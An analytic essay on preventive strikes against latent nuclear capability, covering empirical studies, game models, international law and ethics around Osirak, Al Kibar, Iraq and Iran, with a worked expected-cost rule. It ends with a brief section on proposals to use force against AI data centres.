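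It is much less clear whether latency itself invites attack. Fuhrmann and Tkach used yearly data on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 to study how often one started a militarised dispute with the other. Latency lowered a country's chance of being the target by nearly 40%, while an active weapons programme made no detectable difference. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used their own measures and found no such protection, though latent countries faced more American sanctions. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

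The two studies conflict on deterrence, and Fuhrmann and Tkach called their own result far from definitive. That result may partly reflect which countries build these plants. Canada and the Netherlands, for example, have had few armed disputes for reasons unrelated to their nuclear industries, and statistical controls can only partly allow for that. More importantly, a militarised dispute can be a threat or a show of force, and hardly any have involved bombing a nuclear site. A country could therefore have fewer disputes and still face a greater risk of preventive attack. Mehta and Whitlark predicted in 2017 that latency was more likely to harm Iran's security than to help it. The failure of Iran's threshold strategy fits their prediction better than it fits Fuhrmann and Tkach's result, but it is only one case.

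### How a rational government attacks a state that is not arming

The earlier example of West and East assumed that West knew East was about to arm. In Debs and Monteiro's model, East can arm in secret, and West must decide whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If West finds nothing, it still can't be sure that East is innocent, because East may be hiding its work well.

If West never attacked without proof, East would be tempted to arm and hope to escape notice. If East always armed, West would do better to attack even without proof. But if West always attacked, East would gain nothing by arming, and West would be attacking for no reason. So neither side can always do the same thing. East arms some of the time, just often enough to leave West undecided, and West sometimes attacks without proof.

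A simplified version with invented numbers shows how many of those attacks are mistakes. West would lose 100 if East armed itself. If East is arming, West has a 50% chance of detecting the work, and it always attacks when it does. When West has found nothing, attacking and waiting are equally good for it if the chance that East is arming equals West's loss from an attack divided by 100.

| Cost of an attack to West | How often East arms | Share of attacks without proof that hit an East that was not arming |
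|---|---|---|
| 40 | 57% | 60% |
| 20 | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |

In the middle row, East arms in 100 of 300 cases, and West detects 50 of them. West finds nothing in the other 250 cases. East is arming in 50 of those (20%), and the remaining 200 (80%) are the false positives.

As the attacker stands to lose less by attacking, East arms less often, but a larger share of the attacks made without proof hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro's fuller model also implies that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Better weapons for the attacker therefore make such mistakes more common, though good enough inspections can prevent them.

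Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq as their main example. Washington expected an easy war, did not trust a clean inspection report, and attacked a state that had no weapons programme. But their model assumes that governments draw the right conclusions from what they see, and American agencies kept their estimates almost unchanged through months of searches that found nothing. Part of the error in 2003 was therefore ordinary bad judgement that better analysis could have reduced.

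Al Kibar matches the branch of the model in which West detects the work and attacks. China in 1964 also fits, since American officials thought an attack would be worse than a Chinese bomb, and the rising state can then arm without much fear of attack. Osirak fits less well because the reactor was publicly known, and the uncertainty was about what Saddam would later decide to do with it.

Iran is the hardest case to fit to the model, in which the threat of attack deters any visible build-up large enough to justify a war. Iran enriched uranium to 60% for four years while inspectors measured it, and for most of that time it was neither deterred nor bombed. One explanation is that each step was too small to justify a war. By 2025 the main remaining step was weapons work, which Iran could hide, so the model's account of a rival attacking without proof becomes much more plausible at that point.

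## Whether law and ethics allow an attack on capability alone

On the usual reading of international law, a state may not attack another merely because it could one day build a dangerous weapon. Israel and the United States have therefore mostly argued that Iran was about to become an unstoppable threat, or that they were already at war with it. Philosophers have been more willing to make exceptions, but most of these also depend on what the other state intends.

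### The Charter rule and the Caroline test

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must immediately report to the Council, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter.

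Article 51, read literally, applies only once an attack has begun. Many governments also accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack, and they trace its limits to the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into American territory and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" (quoted in D'Alessandra 2026, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*). The force must also be proportionate to the threat.

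The Caroline test requires both necessity, meaning that nothing short of force would work, and imminence, meaning that the attack is about to come. A government might sincerely believe that only bombs would stop a rival from building a reactor. But it could hardly claim to have no moment for deliberation, since these raids took months to plan.

Some lawyers and officials would go further and allow force against serious threats that are still some way off. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer quoted in Middle East Eye, says most of his colleagues find that position "legally untenable".

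### Stretching "imminent"

The Security Council applied the rule to a preventive attack in 1981. In Resolution 487 it condemned the Osirak raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to put its own nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards. The Council did not explain how close a threat would have to be to justify a raid. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by the lawyer Brian Finucane, the United States found no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and said that one state's capacity to injure or even destroy another was not a sufficient basis for force.

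The Bush administration wanted a looser rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its 2002 National Security Strategy argued that terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without the visible mobilisation that used to give warning, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". Yet American lawyers didn't rely on this doctrine when the United States invaded Iraq the next year. They argued that Iraq's breaches of the Security Council's Gulf War ceasefire resolution gave the United States authority to use force.

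Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, appointed the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which responded to the Bush doctrine in *A More Secure World* (2004). The panel accepted that a state could act alone against an imminent attack, but wanted a state facing a more distant threat to take its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorise force, the panel reasoned, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, because the threat was by definition not imminent.

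But the chance to prevent an attack can end long before the attack would come. In 2007 a Syrian bomb was probably years away, but Israel had only weeks or months before the reactor at Al Kibar might start up and become dangerous to bomb. Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto a request for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, tried to take this problem into account. In a 2012 article he listed factors for judging whether an attack is imminent:

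- how immediate the threat is, and of what kind
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much harm it would probably do
- whether there will be another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders

Bethlehem was writing about armed groups such as terrorists, who may already have decided to attack and are hiding the time and place. His last factor is harder to apply to a state's nuclear programme, because a government whose chance to act is running out must decide soon, but that doesn't make the other state more likely to attack.

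Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, applies a stricter version of the last-chance test to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The adversary must have the capability to attack, it must have irrevocably committed itself to doing so, and the defender must be at its last opportunity to act effectively. If any of the three is missing, Schmitt calls the defender's attack preventive and sees no legal basis for it without the Security Council's approval.

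### What the attackers told the Security Council

Israel gave several justifications for attacking Iran in June 2025. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025) described Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as an "existential and imminent threat" and the attack as the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The letters cited intelligence that Iran had accelerated its secret weapons work, but gave no details. They also listed Iran's missile attacks of 2024 and its support for Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, and referred to an "ongoing armed conflict". According to *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?*, Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador, had already told the Council that the attack was a "preventative strike". That term fits poorly with Israel's claim of self-defence.

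The United States put less weight on timing. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, acting representative Dorothy Shea wrote that the country had acted to defend Israel and to stop Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". She did not call an Iranian attack imminent, but argued that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would not use a bomb. This argument comes close to requiring Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, to prove that it would never use one.

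After the second attack, both governments wrote to the Council again on 10 March 2026. In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, Ambassador Michael Waltz called the operation the latest stage of the conflict Shea had described. He wrote that any judgement of imminence had to consider Iranian conduct going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. According to Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026), Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, argued that Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities would soon have reached a point where Israel could no longer defend itself.

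Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, gave another reason, which he later retracted. He said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so the United States had struck first to protect them. The lawyer Eliav Lieblich, whom D'Alessandra quotes, answered that a state with influence over the first attacker must use it to prevent the attack. A state that helps to start a war can't plead self-defence against the expected response.

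### The claim that the war had never stopped

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest American argument in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* in April 2026. He argued that Iran had attacked Israel and the United States for years, directly and through allied militias, and that the resulting conflict had continued past the ceasefire of June 2025. The parties had made no agreement to end it and were all preparing for more fighting. In a continuing conflict, he wrote, a state need not show before each new operation that an attack is imminent. He said the United States was not relying on imminence.

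If Rubinstein is right, Iran's nuclear programme is just another target in an existing war, so his argument gives no support to a state that wants to attack a rival it is at peace with.

Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany had made a more careful version of the argument in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They accepted that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but thought Israel and Iran had been in one continuous conflict since about October 2023, because Iran was heavily involved in its allies' attacks, had twice fired missiles at Israel itself, and kept threatening to do so again. They argued that a state already fighting a defensive war has more freedom to strike before its enemy escalates. Unlike Rubinstein, they held that the state must still show that each major escalation is necessary and proportionate.

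The 2026 attack was harder to defend by their own reasoning. In passages D'Alessandra reproduces, they pointed out that ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front and that the June strikes had set back the nuclear programme.

Finucane's reply to Rubinstein, in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026), first distinguishes the law on how states fight from the law on whether they may use force at all. The law on how states fight applies as soon as there is an armed conflict, which the capture of a single soldier can create. He notes that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but hardly anyone thinks this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Trump had also announced an "Official END" to the war of June 2025, and the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended.

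Finucane also disputes who started the conflict. Both of Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or Iran's allies. The militias' attacks also may not count as Iran's, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has held that arming a group is not enough to make its attacks the supplier's own. The supplier must have something closer to "substantial involvement" in them.

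In his Lieber Institute article, Schmitt has no doubt that Israel and Iran were at war by June 2025, but he thinks a state must justify its use of force afresh when the fighting changes character after a lull, as it did when Israel turned to nuclear sites. Osirak supports his view, since the Security Council condemned that raid even though Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973 and had never signed an armistice. However, Israel and Iraq had not fought for nearly eight years before the raid, whereas the ceasefire with Iran had lasted eight months.

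### The claim about a future bomb

The other claim, which Rubinstein put in a footnote, would matter far more to states at peace. He wrote that a state facing a "self-avowedly hostile actor" cannot be required to wait until a nuclear missile is ready to launch, and that the last effective chance to protect its people might come before the enemy even has a nuclear weapon. Finucane says the United States has never adopted a doctrine of preventive self-defence, but this footnote comes close to one.

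Lawyers who take the argument seriously have to stretch the idea of an imminent attack in two ways. The enemy must be committed to an attack that it cannot yet carry out, and it must be about to get the means. Schmitt thought a lawyer could reasonably say this of Iran in June 2025, though only narrowly. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and he argued that if it was unclear whether they meant it, those making the threats should bear the risk of a mistake. He also thought Israel could take into account a capability that Iran would probably soon acquire, since Iran could hide a finished bomb underground. He found the case against the strike reasonable too, partly because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later.

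His point about risk is persuasive for Khamenei, but most of the people who die when an attacker misreads a threat did not make the threat. Hostile speeches may show that a government would like to see an enemy destroyed. They are weaker evidence that it has decided to build a bomb, and even weaker evidence that it would use one against a nuclear-armed country.

Milanovic called the June 2025 attack "almost certainly illegal". Finucane argues that possessing nuclear weapons is not by itself an unlawful threat of force, much less a reason for other states to attack. He cites the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which declined to treat possession alone as such a threat. Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), a letter signed by experts based in the United States, called the February attack a clear violation of the UN Charter and found no evidence of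 an imminent Iranian threat.

Governments were more divided than the lawyers. In June 2025 Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack, while France and Germany reaffirmed its right to defend itself. In 2026 Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid taking part in what they considered an illegal war. Iran has cited Resolution 487 in its complaints (The New Region, *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites*, 2025; letter by Araghchi, 2026). But the United States, which voted for that resolution in 1981, can veto a similar one about its own attacks. The customary law on self-defence could change if enough governments come to accept such attacks, which is one reason lawyers care how attackers justify them.

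### Four ethical arguments

An unlawful attack can still be morally right, and philosophers have asked whether the law draws the line in the right place. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat", even if no attack is imminent. A threat is sufficient when the enemy clearly intends to injure the state and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger. His main example of a justified first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. He rejects wars fought only to preserve a balance of power. He does not count boasting as a threat, nor an ordinary arms race unless the arming state breaks an agreed limit. Iran's breach of its safeguards obligations might therefore count against it.

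Walzer's conditions for striking first are easier to apply to armies on a border than to laboratories. His third condition, that waiting would greatly increase the risk, rules out very few attacks, because waiting nearly always looks more dangerous to a state watching a rival approach a bomb. His second, active preparation, is ambiguous, because a government that wants a bomb to deter attack does the same work as one that wants to use it. The case for an attack then depends almost entirely on intent to injure, which is the hardest condition to establish and the easiest for a frightened government to get wrong.

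In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban argues that a rule allowing any state to wage preventive war would make war common, because rivals like India and Pakistan could each cite the other's growing strength and would each fear that the other was about to attack first. He allows a possible exception for attacks on rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a build-up of dangerous capability. A rule that allowed attacks only on such states would permit far fewer wars.

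It would do so only if governments applied the label honestly. In a bitter rivalry each side sees the other as violent and ideological, so the exception could easily turn back into the general licence that Luban feared. Iraq in 2002 fitted the first three parts of his description well, and American analysts got the fourth wrong. People would probably apply his exception most readily to Iran today, yet Luban signed the experts' letter in Just Security against the 2026 attack. The two positions may be consistent, since the letter was about the law and his exception is a moral one.

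In "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006), Jeff McMahan applies to preventive war his view that a person loses the right not to be killed by being morally responsible for a wrongful threat. Soldiers invading a country may meet that condition. But when a state has not decided to attack anyone, the soldiers in its barracks usually have not done anything yet, and some might refuse to fight in an unjust war. The raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer who was working on a reactor under international inspection. It is hard to say what any of them had done to lose their right not to be killed. McMahan does not rule out all preventive attacks, because people already knowingly preparing a wrongful war may be liable to attack before it starts.

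Even a just defensive war kills innocent people, though, and most people accept that when the alternative is much worse. If a raid that killed eleven people prevented a nuclear attack on a city, the rights of those eleven would have been a poor reason to call it off. But an attacker who defends the killing this way has to show that the nuclear attack was likely, and evidence of capability alone is not enough to show that.

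In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose changing the institutions that govern preventive attacks. A state would make its case to the Security Council before attacking and accept an impartial investigation afterwards. If the threat proved unreal, the attacker would face penalties such as paying compensation, which should discourage governments from exaggerating threats. If the Council blocked a justified attack, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies under similar rules.

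The scheme might have worked fairly well for Iraq in 2003, because the Bush administration claimed that Iraq had stocks of weapons, and investigators could check whether they existed. An attack on latent capability is much harder to judge afterwards, because no search can show what the target would have built if left alone. The attacker could therefore argue that nobody had proved it wrong. Powerful states, which are the most able to refuse, would also have to agree to pay.

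### The evidence each standard requires

| Standard | What an attacker must show beyond capability |
|---|---|
| Article 51, read literally | An armed attack has begun |
| Caroline test | An attack is about to come and nothing else will stop it |
| High-level Panel | For a threat that is not imminent, evidence that persuades the Security Council |
| Bethlehem's factors | An attack is probable, and there may be no better chance to stop it |
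| Schmitt's last-window test | The enemy is committed to attacking, and this is the last chance to stop it |
| Continuing conflict | The target's earlier armed attack, and fighting that has not ended; most lawyers also require that the new attack be necessary and proportionate |
| Walzer | Clear intent to injure, active preparation, and much greater danger from waiting |
| Luban's exception | A violent ideology and a record of acting on it |
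| McMahan | The people killed share responsibility for a wrongful threat, or their deaths prevent a far greater and likely harm |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Evidence that others can judge beforehand and investigators can check afterwards |

Luban's exception is the easiest for an attacker to meet, because it depends on a government's character and past, which are mostly public. Most of the other exceptions require a judgement about a particular future attack. In 2007 Bush refused to bomb Al Kibar because his agencies could not confirm even that Syria had a weapons programme. In June 2025 the American agencies had no evidence that Khamenei had ordered a bomb, let alone decided to use one.

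## What it costs to be wrong: a worked calculation

In December 2004 the American judge Richard Posner defended preventive war with simple arithmetic, which Healy (2004) quoted mockingly in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*. Posner imagined an enemy with a 50% chance of attacking later and inflicting a loss of 100 on the victim. Spending 15 on defence would cut the victim's expected loss from 50 to 20, so waiting would cost a total of 35. A preventive strike would cost 5 and end the danger for good, so Posner concluded that the victim should strike.

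Posner's example assumes that the strike always succeeds and never provokes anyone. Suppose instead that it removes only half of the danger and has a 20% chance of provoking an enemy that would otherwise not have attacked. The chance of an attack after the strike is then 35%, and with the same defences the policy's total cost is 34. The strike's advantage over waiting falls from 30 to 1.

### The rule and its parts

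For an attack on latent weapons capability, the sum needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the target, left alone, builds the dangerous weapon.
- *L* is the loss to expect if it does.
- *S* is the cost of striking, including retaliation.
- *d* is the share of the danger that a strike removes if the target was going to build.
- *h* is the chance that a strike makes a builder of a state that would have held back.

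*L* is smaller than the damage a bomb would do, because the state may never use it. If a new nuclear state had a 5% chance of ever using a weapon that would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 50,000 deaths, plus other harms such as bullying its neighbours. A delay counts towards *d* in proportion to its length, so a strike that delays the bomb by five of the twenty years a government is worried about has a *d* of 0.25.

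If the attacker holds back, its expected loss is *pL*. If it strikes, it pays *S* for certain and still faces two dangers. The target may have been going to build and may succeed anyway, which adds *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Or it may have been going to hold back and now builds because of the strike, which adds (1 − *p*)*hL*. Striking is better when

*pL* > *S* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*hL*

Dividing by *L* and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*d* + *h*) > *S*/*L* + *h*, and so

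*p* > (*S*/*L* + *h*) / (*d* + *h*)

Suppose a strike costs a tenth as much as the weapon would, and removes half the danger. The threshold then depends on the backlash:

| Chance of backlash (*h*) | Strike only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% |

Backlash comes only from states that would have held back, so it matters most when the evidence is weak. An attacker certain that its target would not hold back could ignore *h* and consider only whether *d* is greater than *S*/*L*. If it isn't, no evidence can justify the strike, because the strike would do at least as much harm as it prevents.

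### Two mistakes in every three attacks

A government never sees *p* directly. It gets a warning from its intelligence agencies and has to work out how much the warning is worth. Suppose that 10% of the states it watches would build the weapon, that its agencies raise a warning about 90% of those, and that they also raise a false alarm about 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 states:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
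|---|---|---|---|
| Would build | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Would not build | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule divides the true warnings by all the warnings. Here that is 90 out of 270, so a warning raises *p* from 10% to 33%. The agencies catch nine builders in ten, yet two of every three attacks made on their warnings would hit a state that was not going to build. This is because the second row has so many more states that even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false warnings than true ones.

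A *p* of 33% is above the 20% threshold that applies with no backlash but below the 43% threshold that applies when *h* is 20%, so the same warning justifies a strike in the first case and not in the second. With no backlash, attacking all 270 states would stop 45 of the 90 builders. With an *h* of 20%, the attacks would also create 36 new builders, for a net reduction of only nine.

The answer is also sensitive to the 10% starting probability. About 31% of countries with latent nuclear capability have built a bomb, and if we start from that figure, the same warning gives a *p* of 67%, which passes both thresholds. A second warning of the same quality would raise the original 33% to 69%, but only if the two warnings were independent, unlike the reports of Iraq's mobile laboratories.

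Waxman (2009) argues in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons* that rules about how much evidence an attacker needs reflect policy choices about how to balance the risks, though lawyers sometimes treat the amount of evidence as a separate question from whether the attack is wise. In the formula, anyone who demands strong proof is assuming that strikes do serious harm or that backlash is likely.

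### How good real warnings have been

The 90% and 20% above are invented, but we can compare the result with a real record. Miller (2021) checked nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct. But according to the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, the agencies' predictions that a country would pursue nuclear weapons were right only 44% of the time in 1957 and 1958, compared with 84% from 1960 to 1966.

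The early figure would be only just above the 43% threshold. In those two years, the analysts made 14 predictions without hedging, and 6 came true. They wrongly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to seek nuclear weapons, each at least twice. Miller thinks they improved by learning from these failures. His figures probably overstate the warnings' accuracy a little for this purpose, because a country can seek a bomb and never finish one.

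Officials also tend to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys of nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who judged how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Some questions also had two opposite forms, which were given to different people. For example, some officials judged the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, while others judged the chance of the reverse. The average answers to the two forms should have added up to 100% but came to 110%, which suggests a bias towards believing whatever possibility one is asked about.

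These were quick answers to a survey, and an intelligence agency with months to work should do better. But the gap is large enough to change a decision. If a strike cost twice as much as in the example, the threshold with 20% backlash would be 57%. An official who felt 90% sure would think the case overwhelming, but the survey's figures imply that the strike would only break even.

One good objection to treating false positives as the usual error is that American intelligence has underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as it has overestimated it since the 1960s, according to an analysis by Good Authority, a political science site. The analysis called Iraq in 2003 a major exception. Yet *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War had been too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. Both findings can be true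 if agencies expect too many countries to build a bomb but notice too late how far the serious ones have got. An attacker's estimate of *p* would then overstate the threat, while its estimate of the time left to act would understate it.

### What waiting is worth

The rule compares striking now with never striking, but a government can usually also wait, learn more, and strike later. A commenter under Healy's post pointed out that Posner had omitted this. Because a war is irreversible, the commenter said, whoever starts one gives up the chance to fight it later on better terms, which finance textbooks call option value.

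Take the 33% warning again, with *L* at 100, *S* at 10 and *d* at 0.5. Suppose that inspectors could spend a few months in the country, that they would find proof in 70% of the states that were building, and that they would never accuse an innocent one. The attacker strikes only if they find proof. The expected costs are:

| Policy | No backlash | 20% backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 33 | 33 |
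| Strike on the warning | 27 | 40 |
| Wait for inspectors, strike only on proof | 24 | 24 |

Waiting is the better choice in both columns, even though the inspectors miss nearly a third of the builders, because it avoids attacking states that were never going to build.

The danger of waiting is that the opportunity to strike may disappear. With no backlash, waiting is still better unless the probability of this is above 29%. With a 20% backlash, waiting is better whatever that probability is, because even never striking is better than striking on the warning.

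This helps to separate the cases. At Al Kibar the reactor might have started within weeks or months, and Syria, which was hiding the building, was not going to invite inspectors. In Iraq in March 2003, no weapon was about to move beyond the reach of an attack. Inspectors were already at work and needed a few more months. John Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, recalls that the arguments against giving them that time were the summer heat and the strain of keeping troops on standby in Kuwait.

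Quiggin makes a more general argument for waiting. People who plan a war cannot foresee everything that might happen in it, and surprises are mostly bad, so their estimates will be too optimistic. Waiting a few months has simpler consequences, because the threat either grows or fades. One of his readers objected that President Bush saw the unknowns as a risk of waiting, since no one knew what Saddam might give to terrorists. That is a fair objection to waiting for years, but a much weaker one to waiting a few months with inspectors in the country.

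### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting in Kandahar at which Pakistani nuclear scientists had talked with Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, who read from his book *The One Percent Doctrine* on PBS NewsHour, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

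The intuition behind this is that even a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs the harm from acting. As *L* grows, *S*/*L* shrinks towards zero. If there is no backlash, the threshold does too, and any suspicion would justify an attack. *Invading the Moon* (Healy 2004) quotes a parody of this reasoning. It puts the chance of an attack by moon men at five in a billion, but concludes that the United States should attack the moon because the moon men might destroy all life on Earth.

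Backlash keeps the threshold from falling below *h*/(*d* + *h*) as *L* grows, because a state that builds the weapon in response to a strike causes the same loss. With *d* at 0.5 and *h* at 20%, the threshold cannot go below 29%, however terrible the weapon is. For a 1% suspicion to justify a strike with the same *d*, *h* would have to be below about half of one percent.

If 1,000 states each had a 1% chance of building a weapon, ten of them would build one. Attacking all 1,000 would stop five of those ten but, at an *h* of 20%, would cause 198 of the other 990 to build one. In total, 203 states would build weapons instead of ten.

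Cheney has two possible defences. First, he was talking about a response, which need not mean bombing. Questioning a few scientists does little harm and is unlikely to make anyone build a weapon, so a 1% chance may well justify it. Second, Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) notes that the Bush administration plainly did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty.

The other defence is that an invasion can bring *h* close to zero for the country invaded, because the government that might have taken revenge is gone. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, call the attack on Iraq the "paradigmatic application" of the doctrine. They write that Washington expected the war to cost orders of magnitude less than deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam. If *S*/*L* is one hundredth, *d* is 1 and *h* is zero, the threshold is 1%. So the doctrine follows from the rule if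 you believe that a war will be cheap, complete and without consequences elsewhere. But other governments may decide that they need a bomb to avoid being invaded next, and the war in Iraq was expensive.

Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, compare this reasoning to the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction against grave risks. They reply that policies designed to miss fewer real threats will generally produce more false alarms, and that the action itself creates new risks. A precautionary policy therefore has to weigh the risks of going to war as well as the risk of the bomb.

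### What else the rule leaves out

A strike can destroy information. Iran kept inspectors away from its bombed sites after June 2025, so any later warning rests on less evidence. Suppose the detection rate in the earlier example fell from 90% to 50% and the false alarm rate rose from 20% to 40%. A new warning would then raise *p* from 10% to only 12%, and the attacker would have to make its next decision with very little information.

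That matters because there is often a next decision. A strike that delays the program by five years out of twenty has a threshold of 40%, assuming no backlash and a cost of a tenth of *L* again. Four such strikes would cover the whole period at four times the cost, so the threshold would stay at 40% if the fourth worked as well as the first. It probably wouldn't, because targets learn to disperse and build underground.

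Posner counted only the costs "to the nation" that attacks. The philosopher Chris Bertram, commenting on Healy's post, called this a recipe for aggressive war. If an attack costs the attacker 10 and other people 20, counting everyone raises the no-backlash threshold from 20% to 60%. A full account would also include the people outside the attacking state whom the weapon might have threatened, which would raise *L* and lower the threshold.

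Anyone who wants a war can choose inputs that make the calculation favor it. In *Preventive War Commentary*, Posner (2004) concedes that the likelihood of a future attack is hard to gauge, citing Iraq's missing weapons. He does not find this a compelling argument against preventive war. Stern and Wiener propose that experts in a White House office review the full range of expected consequences before the government acts, as such an office already does for costly health and environmental rules.

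### The four cases in the rule

Nobody has measured these quantities for the actual attacks. The ranges below are rough judgements based on what is known today, which is more than the attackers knew. The first figure in each threshold range uses the inputs most favourable to striking, and the second uses the least favourable.

| Case | *p* | *S*/*L* | *d* | *h* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
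| Osirak, 1981 | 30–70% | 0.01–0.05 | 0.1–0.6 | 10–50% | 16–92% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 5–30% | 0.3 to over 1 | about 1 | about 0 | 30% to over 100% |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | 30–80% | 0.01–0.1 | 0.6–0.9 | 0–10% | 1–29% |
| Iran, June 2025 | 15–50% | 0.05–0.3 | 0.2–0.5 | 10–40% | 25% to over 100% |

The strike on Al Kibar passes even with the least favourable inputs, because it did little harm and Syria could not easily replace the reactor. The main dispute is over *p*, but the strike would still pass if *p* were quite modest.

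The invasion of Iraq fails this calculation or, at best, breaks even. It removed almost all the danger that Saddam would build a bomb, but the war's losses may well exceed the expected loss from an Iraqi bomb. Washington assumed a high *p* and a very low *S*, which made the decision look very different. Defenders of the war who think sanctions were failing can still argue for a higher *p* than the table gives.

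Osirak could fall on either side, largely regardless of cost. *d* is near the top of its range on Israel's view of the reactor and near the bottom on Reiter's. People also disagree about where to count Saddam's secret programme. It counts as backlash if he would have held back without the raid. If he was going to build anyway, the raid removed less of the danger than it seemed to, and the programme should be counted as a lower *d*.

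Nearly every input for Iran is disputed. The American agencies thought that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, which lowers *p*, but the weapons research of 2024 raises it. *S* depends on how much of the 2026 war one blames on the June strikes. If that war is judged as a separate decision, it would be very hard to justify on nuclear grounds alone, because it did far more harm than the June strikes and is not known to have destroyed the uranium.

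Debs and Monteiro predicted in 2013 that a limited strike would not end Iran's programme and might even intensify it. The known plants have stayed shut, which so far counts against intensification. Inspectors could narrow the range for *d* a good deal by finding the uranium. They could narrow the range for *h* less, because it depends on a decision that Iran's new leader may not have made yet.

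## Proposals to sabotage or strike AI projects

Since 2023 a few writers have proposed that states use force, or threaten it, against projects to build very powerful artificial intelligence. Most worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, or about superintelligence, which would far surpass human abilities. The usual target would be a data centre, a building full of the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI systems.

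Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during an ongoing war and not to stop anyone from developing AI. The proposals below are for attacks in peacetime, some of them on countries with nuclear weapons.

### A treaty enforced by air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, he argued in Time magazine that six months was far too little. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power used to train any system, and track every chip sold, with no exemption for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster,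 he wrote, the members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should even accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Like the Begin doctrine, Yudkowsky's rule would allow attacks on capability alone. But Begin claimed a right for Israel against its enemies, whereas Yudkowsky's rule would also bind the countries enforcing it. If superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, those countries also wouldn't have to judge another government's intentions, which is the judgement that went wrong most often in the nuclear cases.

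The proposal depends heavily on the premise that a superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who controlled it. Few AI researchers are as sure of this as Yudkowsky, and if it would be dangerous only when certain people controlled it, their intentions would matter again.

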